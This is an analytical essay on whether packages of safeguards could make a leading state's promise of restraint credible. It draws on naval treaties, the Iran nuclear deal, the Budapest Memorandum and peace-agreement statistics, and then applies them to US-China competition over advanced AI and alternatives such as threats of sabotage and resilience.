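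The naval limits worked fairly well for more than a decade. Members had to tell one another the dates and dimensions of new ships but did not have to admit inspectors. This was enough for battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. It was less effective for cruisers, and Japan and Italy built some over the limit of 10,000 tons per ship. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, so the powers began racing to build them until the London treaty of 1930 restricted them. In Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, the historian Ernest May recalls Hedley Bull's warning that the limits on battleships had also encouraged work on aircraft carriers and submarines.

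The political part of the package failed first. In September 1931 the Japanese army began conquering Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and the other powers did little beyond refusing to recognise the conquest. In December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the naval treaty. Its ambassador's note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, rejected the ratios and denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". Less than a year after the treaty expired at the end of 1936, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the old limit allowed. Japan's actions in China had violated the Nine-Power Treaty, but leaving the naval treaty was legal, as a State Department telegram from the time acknowledged.

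The measures that reassured Japan also made aggression less risky for it, which is the same flaw a missile shield has. The United States could not strengthen its western Pacific bases while the naval treaty lasted, so it had little means of forcing Japan out of Manchuria.

The usual alternative explanation for the collapse is that Japan's leaders changed. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition among staff officers to the ministers who had accepted limits. The conflict reached a crisis over the London treaty. In November 1930, a nationalist shot the prime minister who had approved that treaty, and in 1932 naval officers murdered another prime minister. The Great Depression also destroyed much of the trade that had given Japan a reason to cooperate.

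These changes probably account for Japan's decision to leave, but the treaties were also flawed because they had no penalties that would have made aggression in China unattractive to the new leaders. The limits were only part of the reason for the earlier calm, since none of the powers could easily afford an arms race and Congress might never have paid for the whole American programme.

### The Iran nuclear deal

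In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the 90% needed for a bomb, and to limit its stockpile to 300 kilograms for 15 years. It also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, the other states lifted many sanctions.

American officials estimated that, under the limits, Iran would now need at least a year to make enough material for a bomb, compared with two or three months before. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily and monitor the supply of uranium and centrifuge parts. The limits and the inspections depended on each other. Without inspectors, Iran might have worked in secret for most of that year. Inspectors might have discovered a violation only weeks before Iran had enough material if the limits had not been in place.

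The penalty for Iranian violations was a sanctions "snapback". Permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto new sanctions, so Iran could have hoped for protection from Russia or China. The negotiators therefore agreed that if a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto a resolution to keep them lifted.

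No comparable penalty applied to the United States. President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and in March 2015, 47 Republican senators publicly warned Iran that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019.

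The American withdrawal also weakened the snapback. Suppose Iran would lose 10 units if all the sanctions returned, 8 of them from American sanctions. Once the United States had reimposed its sanctions, Iran had only 2 more units to lose by breaking the deal. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a party to the deal.

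Israel, which feared an Iranian bomb more than anyone else did, had never been a party to the deal. In June 2025 it attacked Iran, and the United States joined in. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback that August, shortly before it was due to expire, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China refused to recognise them. The threat of snapback had not stopped Iran's enrichment after 2019, and restoring the sanctions did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites.

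Iran now has far fewer working plants, but outsiders know much less about its uranium. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that inspectors last located 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% at the sites that were later bombed, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can say where that uranium is. The United States and Israel began a second war in February 2026, and in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. The agency reported on 13 November that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant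 at Isfahan that Iran declared last year but has never let it inspect.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to readmit inspectors on 19 November, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's deputy foreign minister had refused four days earlier, saying the war must first end for good and Iran's conditions be met. He also suspected that an inspection would be meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. This is an extreme form of the trade-off between transparency and security. However, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no repairs or rebuilding at the damaged sites since June 2025.

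The limits and inspections in the nuclear deal with Iran were working when the United States left in 2018, so its failure is better evidence that the deal lacked a restraint on the United States than that Iran cheated. A change of American president was enough to end it, as one would expect from the type shift problem. Critics argue that the deal would have failed even without Trump, because its main limits were temporary and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. They may be right that it would have failed in later years.

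### The Budapest Memorandum

About 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up, and Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia. In Budapest on 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek Security Council help for Ukraine if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against it, although Russia could veto this help.

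The American negotiators of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum chose the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees" because they did not want to commit troops. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking it, and Russia put up nothing that it would forfeit by doing so. Ukraine handed over its last warheads in 1996, an almost irreversible step, in return for a promise that Russia could break at any time. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provided for, and Russia refused to take part.

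Russia later faced heavy sanctions, and Western governments sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons. But nobody had agreed on these penalties in 1994, so Russia could hope to avoid them. Even severe penalties may fail to deter an attack if other states decide on them only afterward.

Ukraine may have given up less than it seems. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to build a usable nuclear force while under pressure from both Russia and the United States. It is therefore uncertain whether keeping the warheads would have prevented the invasion. The case does show how little a long period of compliance can prove. Russia left Ukraine's borders alone for 19 years, longer than the naval treaty lasted, though its promise to do so carried almost no penalty if broken. For most of that time, Russia was weak or had enough influence in Kyiv to get much of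 what it wanted without an invasion.

### When a government wants to break free

States that no longer want to fight are also the most likely to accept inspections, so it is hard to separate the effect of a package from the effect of the goodwill that produced it. The most informative periods are when relations had worsened but the measures were still in force. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, but it still gave the required two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty and began no new battleships until the treaty expired. Iran kept to its limits for about a year after the United States left the nuclear deal.

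Japan and Iran both had selfish reasons to wait before breaking their agreements. Breaking the naval limits early would have freed American shipyards from them too, and Iran hoped that European trade would make up for American sanctions. These reasons came partly from the agreements themselves, so even a failing package can delay a break. The delay is useful only if the other side takes advantage of it. In their introduction, Goldstein and Maurer say Britain and the United States rearmed slowly in the 1930s because of the naval limits themselves.

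In the packages that lasted, the parties had also settled the dispute most likely to cause a war, an advantage that the earlier conditions for layering omit. Argentina and Brazil had resolved their quarrel over the dams before they began inspections, and Germany gave up its claim to Polish land as part of the package. Japan's ambitions in China and the conflict between Iran and Israel remained unresolved. In the game, a settlement reduces $V_D$, the gain from exploitation, so a smaller penalty deters it. If a settlement reduced that gain from 8 to 3, penalties worth 4 would restrain a state that would otherwise have ignored them.

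None of these states came near a decisive advantage, so the cases are much better evidence of whether packages survive a change of leadership than of whether they survive a large shift in power. Ukraine comes closest to showing the effect of such a shift, because it disarmed while Russia recovered its strength, and Russia broke its promise.

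## Do agreements with more safeguards last longer?

Five packages between rival states are too few to show whether adding safeguards makes peace last longer. Statistical studies of peace agreements cover many more cases, most of them civil wars. Civil wars raise a similar problem of restraint because rebels who sign an agreement usually have to disarm, and the government can then destroy them if it breaks its word. Barbara Walter (2002), in *Committing to Peace*, notes that even enemies who have settled their grievances fear an attack once they begin to demobilise. She argues that their promises become credible only if an agreement combines outside enforcement with a share of power for each side. Most later studies test the simpler claim that more safeguards are better.

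### Counting safeguards

Political scientists use survival analysis to study how long peace lasts after a war, much as medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment. They estimate the hazard, the chance that fighting resumes in a given year if it has not already resumed, and compare it across agreements with different terms.

Virginia Page Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, studied ceasefires between states and found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long peace lasted. In her theory, such measures change what each side would gain by fighting, reduce uncertainty about intentions, and stop accidents from escalating.

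In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) studied the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of four kinds of power the former enemies shared or divided: political, territorial, military and economic. An agreement might give rebels seats in the cabinet, autonomy for their region, posts in the army and a share of oil revenue. Peace was more likely to last when an agreement covered more of the four.

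Mattes and Savun (2009), in *Fostering Peace After Civil War*, distinguished two kinds of safeguards. The first kind reduces fear. Power-sharing, for example, makes a group harder to destroy. The second kind makes returning to war worse for the parties, which is close to what the penalty $m$ does in the game of promise and attack. In agreements signed between 1945 and 2005, provisions of the second kind made renewed war less likely. A year later, in *Information, Agreement Design, and the Durability of Civil War Settlements*, they argued that peace can also break down because each side is unsure how strong the other is, and that agreements can guard against this.

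DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen (2009), in *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements*, replied to Hartzell and Hoddie that some kinds of power-sharing shorten an agreement's life, because they are burdensome for the government and hard to carry out. Their objection also matters for a promise of restraint, because the strong state would bear most of the burden of a package and would also be best able to walk away.

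### Adding up and working together

Two safeguards can be useful together simply because each is useful alone. Statisticians call this an additive effect. If each safeguard helps more when the other is present, the two interact. A survival model can distinguish these possibilities. Let $x_1$ be 1 if an agreement provides for peacekeepers and 0 if it does not, let $x_2$ do the same for power-sharing, and let $h$ be the hazard:

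$$\ln h = a + \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \beta_3x_1x_2.$$

The terms $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure the effect of each safeguard alone, and $\beta_3$ measures their interaction. Suppose the yearly risk of war is 20% with neither safeguard and 10% with either one. If $\beta_3$ is zero, each safeguard halves the risk whether or not the other is present, so the risk with both is 5%. If the risk with both is only 2%, then $\beta_3$ is negative, and combining the safeguards reduces the risk by more than their separate effects would.

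Layering safeguards can work even if they don't interact, as in the earlier calculations, where each measure halved the odds of aggression. But Walter thinks that outside enforcement and power-sharing need each other, and only evidence of an interaction would support that stronger claim.

Hartzell and Hoddie's count of power-sharing forms cannot provide that evidence, because it gives the step from one form to two the same weight as the step from three to four and treats any two forms as equivalent. Fortna's finding that stronger agreements last longer is compatible with either kind of effect, and so is Mattes and Savun's finding that a particular type of provision helps.

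Some studies assess agreements as a whole. Ramzi Badran (2014) examined periods of peace within states from 1946 to 2010 and found that agreements designed to address every obstacle to cooperation did most to keep the peace. The provisions might have strengthened one another, but such agreements probably also contain more provisions, so their separate benefits could simply have added up. Madhav Joshi and Michael Quinn raise this question in the title of a 2015 article, *Is the Sum Greater than the Parts?* A link between agreements' overall scores and peace cannot settle it, because the same link would appear if each provision helped independently.

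DeRouen and Chowdhury (2016) come closer to Walter's question by studying mediation and UN peacekeeping together. They argue that mediators build trust and help write a workable agreement, and that peacekeepers then limit violence while the parties carry it out. An interaction is plausible because peacekeepers have an easier job if the agreement is well written. To show one, a study would have to find that peacekeepers reduce the risk by a larger proportion after mediated agreements than after others, not just that agreements with both do better than agreements with neither.

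### A comparison of combinations

*Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict to Peace* (Kumek, Duran and Çiçek, 2026) tests combinations of safeguards directly by comparing 34 comprehensive peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2012. It counts an agreement as successful if no renewed conflict killed 25 or more people in any of the next 15 years. Half of the agreements succeeded. The researchers group the agreements by the combination of features they had and look for combinations that usually went with success, rather than estimating the average effect of each safeguard.

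The study considers five factors: power-sharing, justice for wartime abuses, political and military reforms, international assistance, and how fully the parties carried out the agreement. None was necessary for success. Agreements that combined power-sharing and a high level of implementation with either broad reforms or strong international assistance were usually followed by peace. The agreements in El Salvador in 1992, Bosnia in 1995 and Liberia in 2003 had all four of these features.

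Kumek and colleagues conclude that a deficit in any one type of mechanism significantly raises the risk of renewed conflict. Their own results make this hard to accept, because two of the five combinations they call sufficient for peace consist only of missing safeguards. One is the absence of both power-sharing and strong justice provisions. Calling this combination sufficient is also an overstatement, since only four of the nine agreements that had it kept the peace.

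The published scores for each agreement allow a simpler comparison. Six of the 12 agreements whose text was strong on at most one of power-sharing, justice, reform and international assistance succeeded. Only one of the eight that were strong on two succeeded, compared with 10 of the 14 that were strong on three or four. If each additional safeguard made success more likely, the agreements strong on two should have done better than those strong on one or none.

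Most of the failures in the middle group had power-sharing and international assistance but no broad reforms. The next table separates the agreements that had both from the rest. Reforms count as broad if an agreement covered at least 13 of the 16 kinds that Kumek and colleagues list.

| Agreements that kept the peace | Without broad reforms | With broad reforms |
|---|---|---|
| **Power-sharing and strong international assistance** | 1 of 7 | 7 of 10 |
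| **Only one of these, or neither** | 5 of 10 | 4 of 7 |

Among agreements with both power-sharing and international assistance, those with broad reforms had a success rate 56 percentage points higher than those without. Among other agreements, the difference was only 7 points. We would expect this pattern if reforms worked better in combination with the other two measures. A sensible explanation is that former enemies who share a cabinet still have reason to fear an unreformed army and police force.

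The evidence is much weaker than it looks in the table. The 49-point gap between 56 and 7 points has a standard error of about 31, so chance could easily have produced it. Anyone who compares enough combinations will also find some large gaps. The result also depends on how many kinds of reform an agreement must cover to count as broad. Three of the failed agreements, in Rwanda in 1993 and in Sierra Leone in 1996 and 1999, covered 12 each. If 12 were enough, the top row would become 1 of 4 and 7 of 13, and the gap would fall to 22 points.

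### Who signs strong agreements?

Any comparison between strong and weak agreements is misleading because former enemies choose the terms themselves. As with the packages between rival states, goodwill may explain both the safeguards and the peace. Fortna calls agreements "epiphenomenal" on this view, meaning that they merely reflect how likely war already was. But enemies who expect trouble may also insist on more safeguards, so stronger agreements may appear where war is more likely.

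These two kinds of selection distort the results in opposite directions. Suppose that war resumes after 60% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones, and that a strong agreement halves both risks. If four-fifths of strong agreements follow hard cases and four-fifths of weak ones follow easy cases, war resumes after 26% of strong agreements and 28% of weak ones, so strong agreements look almost useless. Now suppose that agreements have no effect, but that four-fifths of strong ones follow easy cases and four-fifths of weak ones follow hard cases. War then resumes after 28% of strong agreements and 52% of weak ones, so strong agreements seem to cut the risk nearly in half.

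Fortna controls for factors that affect the prospects for peace whatever the agreement says, such as how decisively one side won, how deadly the war was and the two sides' relative strength. Stronger agreements still lasted longer. In her book *Peace Time*, which covers ceasefires from 1946 to 1998, she also finds that states usually make stronger agreements when peace is hardest to keep. If so, a simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would understate the value of safeguards.

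This is a good answer to the claim that agreements are scraps of paper, but it covers only differences that a researcher can measure. Two governments may know that neither wants another war, and data on casualties and army sizes won't show this. In *Do Stronger Cease-fire Agreements Keep Peace Longer after War?*, Chiba (2015) models the strength of an agreement and the length of the peace together, allowing the unexplained parts of the two to be related, as they would be if hidden goodwill produced both. Using data from 1914 to 2001, Chiba still finds that strong agreements stabilise peace. The correction depends on the model's assumptions about how the hidden factors are related, but two different methods support the same conclusion.

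Chiba also argues that an agreement's strength matters little just after a war, when both sides have a fair idea of who would win another. It matters more later, as unexpected events make that shared judgement less reliable. This is encouraging for a promise of restraint, which has to last through a change in power that nobody can predict exactly.

Studies of civil wars face the same selection problem. Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA signed an agreement in 1994 with power-sharing and strong international assistance, then went back to war. Their 2002 agreement had fewer reforms and no comparable power-sharing, but peace lasted. By the time they signed it, the army had killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, and effectively won. Someone who only counted the safeguards in the two agreements would conclude that less power-sharing is better.

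### Signed and carried out

Parties that agree to safeguards may not carry them out. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) looked at 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties carried out those terms completely.

Joshi and Quinn reached a similar result for whole agreements in *Implementing the Peace* (2015). Among comprehensive agreements signed since 1989, peace lasted longer when the parties implemented more of the agreement. Peace with armed groups that had not signed also lasted longer. Joshi and Quinn argue that carrying out an agreement helps solve the commitment problem by normalizing relations between the enemies. Kydd's theory of reassurance suggests another reason, since each completed step may be one that a party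 planning to cheat would have avoided.

The scores from Kumek and colleagues suggest that the effect of safeguards depends heavily on implementation. Seventeen agreements combined power-sharing with strong international assistance. The parties largely carried out nine of these, and eight of the nine kept the peace. They carried out less of the other eight, and all eight failed. Implementation made no such difference in the agreements that lacked one or both safeguards. Three of the seven with high implementation succeeded, as did six of the ten with low implementation.

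Implementation should not be credited with the whole difference. War can cause poor implementation as well as result from it, because renewed fighting stops governments from carrying out reforms. The implementation scores cover the ten years after each signing, and some of the fighting happened within those years. Four of the eight failures scored only slightly below the cut-off, including Rwanda's agreement, even though genocide began there within a year of the signing. Rwanda's high score suggests that the measure includes reforms made after the war had resumed and one side had won. If those four agreements had counted as largely carried out, the success rate in the better-implemented group would fall from eight in nine to eight in thirteen.

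Outside help seems to make implementation more likely. *International Third Parties and the Implementation of Comprehensive Peace Agreements* reports that, between 1989 and 2015, credible offers of money and other resources helped persuade reluctant parties to keep their obligations. Verification has a less consistent record. In *Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace*, Mac Ginty, Joshi and Lee (2019) found that peacekeepers helped peace last longer but found no such benefit from verification mechanisms. This may be because the monitors' findings led to no penalty.

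### What carries over to a much stronger state

International involvement has the best record of any safeguard, but it is also the one a superpower is least likely to accept. Outside guarantees and peacekeepers both lengthened peace in Fortna's study, and 30 of the 34 agreements that Kumek and colleagues compared had at least some international assistance. Peacekeepers can stand between Liberia's army and a rebel group, but no outside force could protect China from a United States with a decisive strategic advantage, and no donor could offer Washington enough money to change its mind.

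Four of the 34 agreements did not provide for international assistance, and two of those succeeded, in South Africa and Bangladesh. South Africa is the more interesting case because, under the 1993 settlement, the white minority gave up control of the state to a majority that could outvote it permanently. The settlement guaranteed larger parties cabinet seats for five years and included broad reforms and protections for rights, and the parties carried out most of it. But white South Africans still owned much of the economy and held many senior posts in the army and civil service, so the new government needed their cooperation. A state whose AI could do most of the work of running the economy, army and civil service would not need its rival's cooperation in the same way.

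Power-sharing is also hard to apply to the United States and China. After a civil war, former enemies have to live under one government, so each can hold part of it. The nearest equivalent for the two countries would be joint control of something physical, such as chips whose limits can't be changed without both countries' signatures. Joint control would require the leading state to give up more than restraint does, because its rival could veto some uses of its most valuable technology.

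None of the wars in these studies gave one side a lasting ability to impose its will on every rival. Fortna could control for relative strength only within the range that existed between 1946 and 1998, so her results don't show how much a joint commission helps when one member can safely ignore it. The studies also exclude rivals who never reached an agreement because no available safeguards were enough, so they cannot show how often a package of safeguards persuades a frightened state to wait.

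Even the best results might leave such a state unconvinced. In Kumek and colleagues' data, power-sharing with strong international assistance and high implementation failed in one of nine cases, or 11%, and the rival in the earlier examples attacked at any risk above 10%. Renewed fighting in Sierra Leone was terrible, but the parties could negotiate again, whereas a state that lost its independence to a rival with a decisive advantage might never get another chance.

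## Would a package work for advanced AI, and how does it compare with the alternatives?

An American promise of restraint to China would have to survive both growing American power and changes of leader. The US government might also build forbidden systems in secret or bring down China's government through covert action. The table shows how each of the seven measures in the package already described addresses these dangers. A dash means the measure does little about that danger.

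| Measure | Growing power | Changed leaders | Secret violation | Covert action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public pledge, with regular talks** | – | Weak | – | – |
| **Appointing officials who respect sovereignty** | – | – | – | Weak |
| **Sovereignty rules in government AI, with a public procedure for changing them** | – | Weak | – | Weak |
| **Law requiring Congress to approve any first strike** | – | Weak | – | – |
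| **Full reports to Congress on secret weapons and covert action** | – | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| **AI chips in a third country's custody, as a fixed share of the American total** | Weak | Strong | – | – |
| **Inspections that use both hardware and people** | – | Weak | Strong | – |

Most of the measures restrain new leaders at least a little, but only the deposit of chips abroad addresses growing power. The deposit grows with the American stock of chips, though a much stronger United States might seize it or learn to do without it. Chips with limits that neither government could change without the other would also help address growing power, but they may be years away.

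The measures in the covert action column are all weak. Inspectors at a data centre might not notice that an approved model was running a campaign to overthrow a foreign government. The country holding the chips would hesitate to confiscate them without proof that Washington was responsible, which covert action is designed to hide. Confiscating them on weaker evidence would make false alarms more likely.

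### Two scenarios

The rival in the earlier example sees a 40% chance that the American government is opportunistic and a 20% chance that it is expansionist. The deposit of chips would deter an opportunistic government but not an expansionist one. The appointments and the law on first strikes each halve the odds that the government is expansionist. As before, the rival attacks at any risk above 10%.

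| | Risk if the advantage has a 25% chance | Risk if the advantage is certain |
|---|---|---|
| **No package** | 15.0% | 60.0% |
| **The package works as planned** | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| **Other governments also have a 10% chance of becoming expansionist** | 3.8% | 15.3% |
| **The deposit also has a 20% chance of failing to deter opportunists** | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| **Governments may change, and there is no deposit** | 14.4% | 57.6% |

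The package can have serious flaws and still prevent a war when the rival is unsure that the advantage is coming. Even with the possible change of government, the deposit could fail 58% of the time before the risk reached 10%. But when the advantage is certain, a 10% chance of a change for the worse is enough to make the rival attack, even if the deposit works perfectly.

This is why Patell and Guest are hopeful only about the uncertain case. In the certain case, even the table overstates how well the package would work, because an aggressive government will then give up more to look restrained. The appointments and the law would probably cut the odds by less than half.

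The uncertainty may not last, however. With both flaws, the package keeps the risk below 10% only while the rival puts the chance of the advantage below about 42%. If American AI kept improving quickly, a package that had worked for years could stop working even if no one broke a rule. Washington would have to strengthen it as the evidence of an advantage grew.

The last row of the table, which has no deposit, is a more immediate problem because Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept one today. Without the deposit, the rival attacks even when it is unsure that the advantage is coming. The same 14.4% risk applies if an opportunistic government can always use covert action to exploit its rival without losing the chips. These figures are based on opportunists making the appointments and signing the law as readily as a restrained government would. If those steps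 also put off some opportunists, a package without a deposit would do better.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on threats instead of promises. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Other states have a reason to stop a superintelligence project because it would threaten its builder's rivals if the builder kept control, and endanger everyone if the builder lost it. Fear of sabotage should therefore deter a government from trying.

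Hendrycks and colleagues think that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they propose that governments say clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They also point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

On this view, a promise of restraint is irrelevant. In a reply to critics, which Patell and Guest quote, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." This is too strong as an objection to a package. In the example, the rival never fully trusts the United States, but it waits if it thinks the risk is low enough.

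Delaney makes a narrower objection in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He finds it hard to imagine anything the US could do before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards, except possibly building AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to build AI without this safeguard.

Delaney also gives a reason why the promise might need less support. A state could be sure of defeating its rival and still lose a lot by fighting. It would have to divert resources from a booming economy and give up trade, and a few surviving nuclear warheads could destroy its cities. In the game, these losses would lower $V_D$, the gain from exploitation, so a smaller deposit would be enough.

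The main objection to MAIM is that its threat would be both hard to believe and dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, who had already criticised the idea with two colleagues in 2025, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, or tell exactly when the other's AI had become dangerous enough to justify an attack. Each side would watch the other obsessively and might start a war because it misread the other. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might also be able to block any attack.

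Delaney agrees that there is no clear point at which AI becomes intolerable, but thinks threats can work without one. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and this uncertainty probably makes it more careful. China could also start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show Washington where the limits were before anyone fired a missile.

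He divides the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He puts the chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60%, and the chance that Washington would back down at 60%. Together these give

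$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 25\%.$$

The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they are a useful answer to the claim that MAIM already describes the world.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives the idea some theoretical support. In its simplest model, the United States and China each choose once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Their economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make matters worse. Repeating the game also makes matters worse, although it often helps cooperation in other models. Conditions improve only when Root adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to terrorists. These dangers could give the two governments a reason to cooperate against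 the spread of such systems.

The United States would find it hard to combine threats of sabotage with a restraint package. It could damage Chinese data centres without threatening China's survival. But if an aggressive American government were twice as likely as a restrained one to make such threats, the threats would double the odds Beijing assigns to the government being aggressive, cancelling the effect of the appointments.

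China could also resort to sabotage. If it lost only 0.3 from sabotage, instead of the 1 it would lose in a war, it would prefer sabotage to waiting whenever the risk of exploitation was above 3%. A package that reduced the risk to 5.9% would keep China from starting a war but not from sabotage, which could still grow into a war.

Vulnerability could support restraint in one way. If China could reliably disable American AI later, it would have less reason to attack now. Exposed data centres would then work like a deposit that China itself could destroy. But China would have to believe it could still disable American AI after that AI had become much better at defending itself, which is when China would most need to.

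### Being able to survive an attack

In February 2026, Mazarr proposed a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather more intelligence on AI around the world, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disable.

The strategy centres on the last of these, resilience, which includes protecting power grids and other vital systems, improving cybersecurity and preparing people to cope with disruption. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. He believes peace between the superpowers depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, so that neither could gain by attacking, and that a standing threat to attack first would have made that peace less secure.

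Mazarr's case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries would still need testing and factories would still need to make the products, so he doubts that either side would face a sudden choice between attack and submission. He accepts that a single dramatic breakthrough could change this, and that leaders might act on even a mistaken belief in one. Resilience would still be useful then, but the promises would be under much greater strain. He also thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

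Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put survival ahead of winning. In April, they proposed that the United States make American AI harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course the technology took. Under their strategy, the country would not try to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down.

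Rideout would protect the United States without relying on China's cooperation. But it would do less to reassure China, which fears what the United States might do after surviving the transition. Like the missile shield discussed earlier, defences against Chinese weapons could make it safer for the United States to attack.

Resilience is much more useful to a restraint package when the rival has it too. Winter-Levy and Lalwani observe in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that fear of nuclear retaliation has long made it hard for states to fully impose their wishes on nuclear-armed rivals. If China could keep its ability to retaliate, along with protected communications and power supplies, it would lose less from an attempt to exploit it. In the game, this lowers $V_B$ and therefore raises $c/V_B$, the level of risk at which the rival attacks.

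| China's loss if exploited | China attacks if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 4 | 25% |

If the loss fell to 5, China would wait if the chance of the advantage was 25%, even without a package. If it fell to 4, the package with both flaws would prevent an attack even when the advantage was certain, since the risk was then 23.8%. Washington could help by not trying to undermine China's nuclear deterrent. Many American officials would dislike this, because a China that could survive American pressure could also resist it in a dispute over Taiwan.

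But some forms of resilience would damage the package. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry, but inspectors need to know where the chips are to rule out secret data centres. Stronger walls, backup power and better cybersecurity would protect a site without concealing it. His plan to keep investing in AI also has a drawback, since it might convince Beijing that a decisive American lead was more likely.

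### Keeping AI capabilities level

China would have less to fear if neither it nor the United States got far ahead. Supporters of a balance of AI capabilities want the two to advance at a similar pace, perhaps helped by the hardware limits described earlier. Delaney describes a version in which both countries advance slowly and safely while the threat of sabotage deters either from racing ahead.

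Patell and Guest treat this as a separate strategy, though they admit the distinction is partly a matter of definition. Suppose the United States had very powerful AI, but Beijing could verify that hardware limits stopped the AI from designing new weapons. One could say that the United States lacked a decisive advantage, or that it had one and was restraining itself.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to measure such a balance. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading, and that the two sides could reach different conclusions about who was ahead. One side might also have secretly hacked the other's military networks, and the victim would then overestimate its strength. Both could then enter a war expecting to win. Another objection is that the leading country would have to give up its lead.

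A rough balance could still support a package, because the balance would not have to rule out an advantage. In the example with both flaws, it would have to keep the chance of an advantage below 42%. Sharing some capabilities might achieve this when no additional promise would. But if Washington gave China systems that also improved Chinese weapons, Washington would have to fear being exploited itself.

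Eric Drexler, who proposed active shields in 1987, would aim for a balance of defences instead. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he suggests that advanced AI could design and build defensive weapons on a huge scale, and develop ways to verify that the weapons were defensive. States could then press their rivals to accept an arrangement that benefited both sides. He assigns 95 points to each side if both choose defensive security. If only one side seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100.

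With these numbers, a state that was sure its rival would stick to defence could still gain 5 points by seeking domination. The benefits of cooperation would not be enough by themselves, so the defences would have to make domination impossible. Drexler is confident that AI could provide such defences, but nobody has built them.

He does offer a useful way to apply pressure without contradicting a promise, using Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat commits a state to a punishment it might prefer not to carry out, while a warning describes what it would do anyway in its own interest. Washington could promise not to attack Chinese AI projects and still warn Beijing that it would defend itself if attacked, but it could not also threaten to destroy a Chinese data centre that grew too large.

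### Stopping before superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues discuss a more drastic option, an international agreement to restrict or halt the development of the most advanced AI. As long as a halt held, neither country could gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence, so a promise of restraint would be unnecessary.

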